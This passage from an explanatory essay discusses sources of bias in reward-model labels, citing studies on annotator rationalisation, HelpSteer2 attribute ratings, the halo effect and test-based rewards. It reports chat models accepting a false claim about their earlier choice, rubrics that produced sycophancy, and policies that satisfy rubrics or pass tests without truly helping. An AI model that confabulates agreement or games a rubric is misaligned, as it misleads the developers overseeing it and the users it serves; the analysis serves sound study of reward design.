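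The 91% figure overstates how many participants were fooled. Wu counted only explicit objections, and 40% of participants showed some awareness of the swaps during or after the task. Some gave reasons that matched their original choice, so they may have written from memory without reading the page closely. Participants agreed with the dataset's labels only 56.1% of the time, which suggests many choices were close or careless. People may be better at defending a strong preference. The experiment shows that annotators can write a plausible reason for a choice they didn't make, but it doesn't show how often the reasons for their real choices are wrong.

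AI annotators have a related weakness. Wu told 15 chat models that they had preferred the answer they had just rejected. Nine nearly always corrected the mistake when their earlier reasoning was still in the conversation. DeepSeek-R1 accepted the false claim 1.5% of the time when its reasoning was present, but 51.7% of the time when the conversation contained only its earlier choice. An AI annotator's explanation may therefore depend more on the text in the conversation than on any stable preference.

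An annotator may choose an answer because it names a product, but sincerely write that it is "more practical". If a method treats that reason as accurate, it will train the reward model to score promotion as practicality. Written reasons still have an advantage over bare choices, because other people can check some of them. If an annotator writes that an answer won because its arithmetic was correct, a developer can check the arithmetic and discard the label if it was wrong.

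Written explanations do not always improve a reward model. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin et al., 2024) collected choices and explanations from human annotators and used 6,766 pairs for training. A model that learned to write an explanation before naming the winner scored 88.1% on RewardBench, while the same kind of model trained only to name the winner scored 90.0%. The dataset was small, and the explanations had no fixed structure. RewardBench mostly measures how often a model picks the better answer, so the result does not show whether the explanations reduced any particular bias.

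### Rating each attribute separately

Annotators can rate correctness, helpfulness and style separately instead of explaining a choice. When they make an overall choice, they weigh these qualities against each other, but nobody records the weights. With separate ratings, the developer sets the weights, for example by counting correctness twice as much as helpfulness and ignoring style. The developer then defines quality openly instead of trying to infer its meaning from the labels.

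Wang and colleagues had annotators rate each answer on five-point scales for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, then choose the better answer and mark it as slightly better, better or much better. At least three people judged most pairs. The researchers discarded pairs on which the annotators disagreed widely or had no clear preference on average, and kept 7,118. This made the labels more consistent, but it could not remove a bias that all the annotators shared.

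The ratings help only if annotators can rate each attribute independently. In *The Halo Effect*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) showed students one of two interviews with the same college instructor, who was warm in one and cold in the other. Students who saw the warm version found his appearance, mannerisms and accent appealing, while those who saw the cold version found them irritating. Their overall impression had changed their ratings of specific attributes.

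The same effect could carry promotion into a rating of correctness. Suppose a swayed annotator's overall impression of an answer is q + s, where q is quality and s is promotion, and half of that impression spills over into the correctness rating. The rating is then

q + ½(q + s) = 1.5q + 0.5s

With separate ratings, promotional style accounts for a quarter of the difference between a good promotional answer and a poor plain one, compared with half when the annotator only chooses the better answer. Separate ratings therefore reduce the bias in this example but do not remove it, even if the developer gives style no weight.

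Wang and colleagues' data may contain an example. Annotators preferred the second answer in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%. They also rated the second answer as more helpful in 39.3% of pairs and the first in 33.9%, so rating helpfulness separately left the imbalance about as large. This may have been a position bias, as with the stockings, or stronger models may have written more of the second answers. Across all pairs, the difference in helpfulness ratings correlated at 0.90 with the overall preference, so the two measures contained much the same information.

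Adding more attributes did not improve accuracy either. A reward model trained on helpfulness alone scored 93.0% on RewardBench, while one trained on all five ratings scored 92.4%. Wang and colleagues got their best result, 94.1%, by combining helpfulness ratings with choices. When they used that reward to train Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct with reinforcement learning, its average answer on MT-Bench grew by 27%, from about 1,730 to 2,200 characters. Its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval also rose, from 38.1% to 57.6%, which they took as a sign that the extra text was useful. But an AI judge produced that win rate, so it doesn't establish how much of the added length was useful.

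A rubric can leave less room for a general impression by breaking an attribute into narrow questions. For the budgeting answer, it could ask whether the sums are correct, whether the method suits the user's income and whether the answer states the app's price. Two people can compare answers to these questions more easily than two ratings of "helpfulness". But the developer has to write the questions, choose their weights and update them when the policy produces answers that satisfy the rubric without helping the user. A badly chosen criterion can also create its own bias, as when Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2026) produced sycophancy with rubrics about supportiveness and empathy.

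### Replacing the label with a test

A program can grade some tasks without an annotator. It can compare the answer to a mathematics problem with a known solution, run code on test cases or count the letters in a word. The reward can be 1 if the answer passes and 0 if it fails, however long, confident or flattering the answer is.

Wang and colleagues give an example where such a test would have helped. They asked their trained models how many times the letter r occurs in "strawberry". Four of the five models, three trained with versions of DPO and one with a form of reinforcement learning, answered two. The fifth, trained with a different reinforcement learning algorithm, REINFORCE, correctly answered three. One question is too little evidence to compare the algorithms, but a program could have assigned the right reward to all five answers.

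A test removes the annotator's bias from the reward, but not every bias from the policy. If good answers are more likely to contain promotion, training against even a perfect test of quality makes promotion more common. A test also checks only what its designer included. Code can pass every test case and still fail on other inputs, and a mathematical answer can reach the right number through invalid steps.

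Many responses can be checked only in part. A program can verify the sums in a household budget and look up the price of an app. But to learn whether the budget helps the user save money, a developer would have to follow the user for months and compare the result with what would have happened otherwise. There may be no accepted test for comforting a grieving person, judging a quarrel between friends or writing a poem.

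When a task is partly checkable, a developer can run the test first and ask annotators to choose only between answers that pass. The two answers in each pair are then equal on the checked part of quality, so that part cannot explain the choices. But clarity, tone and unchecked advice may still vary with length or promotion, and then the labels cannot separate their effects.
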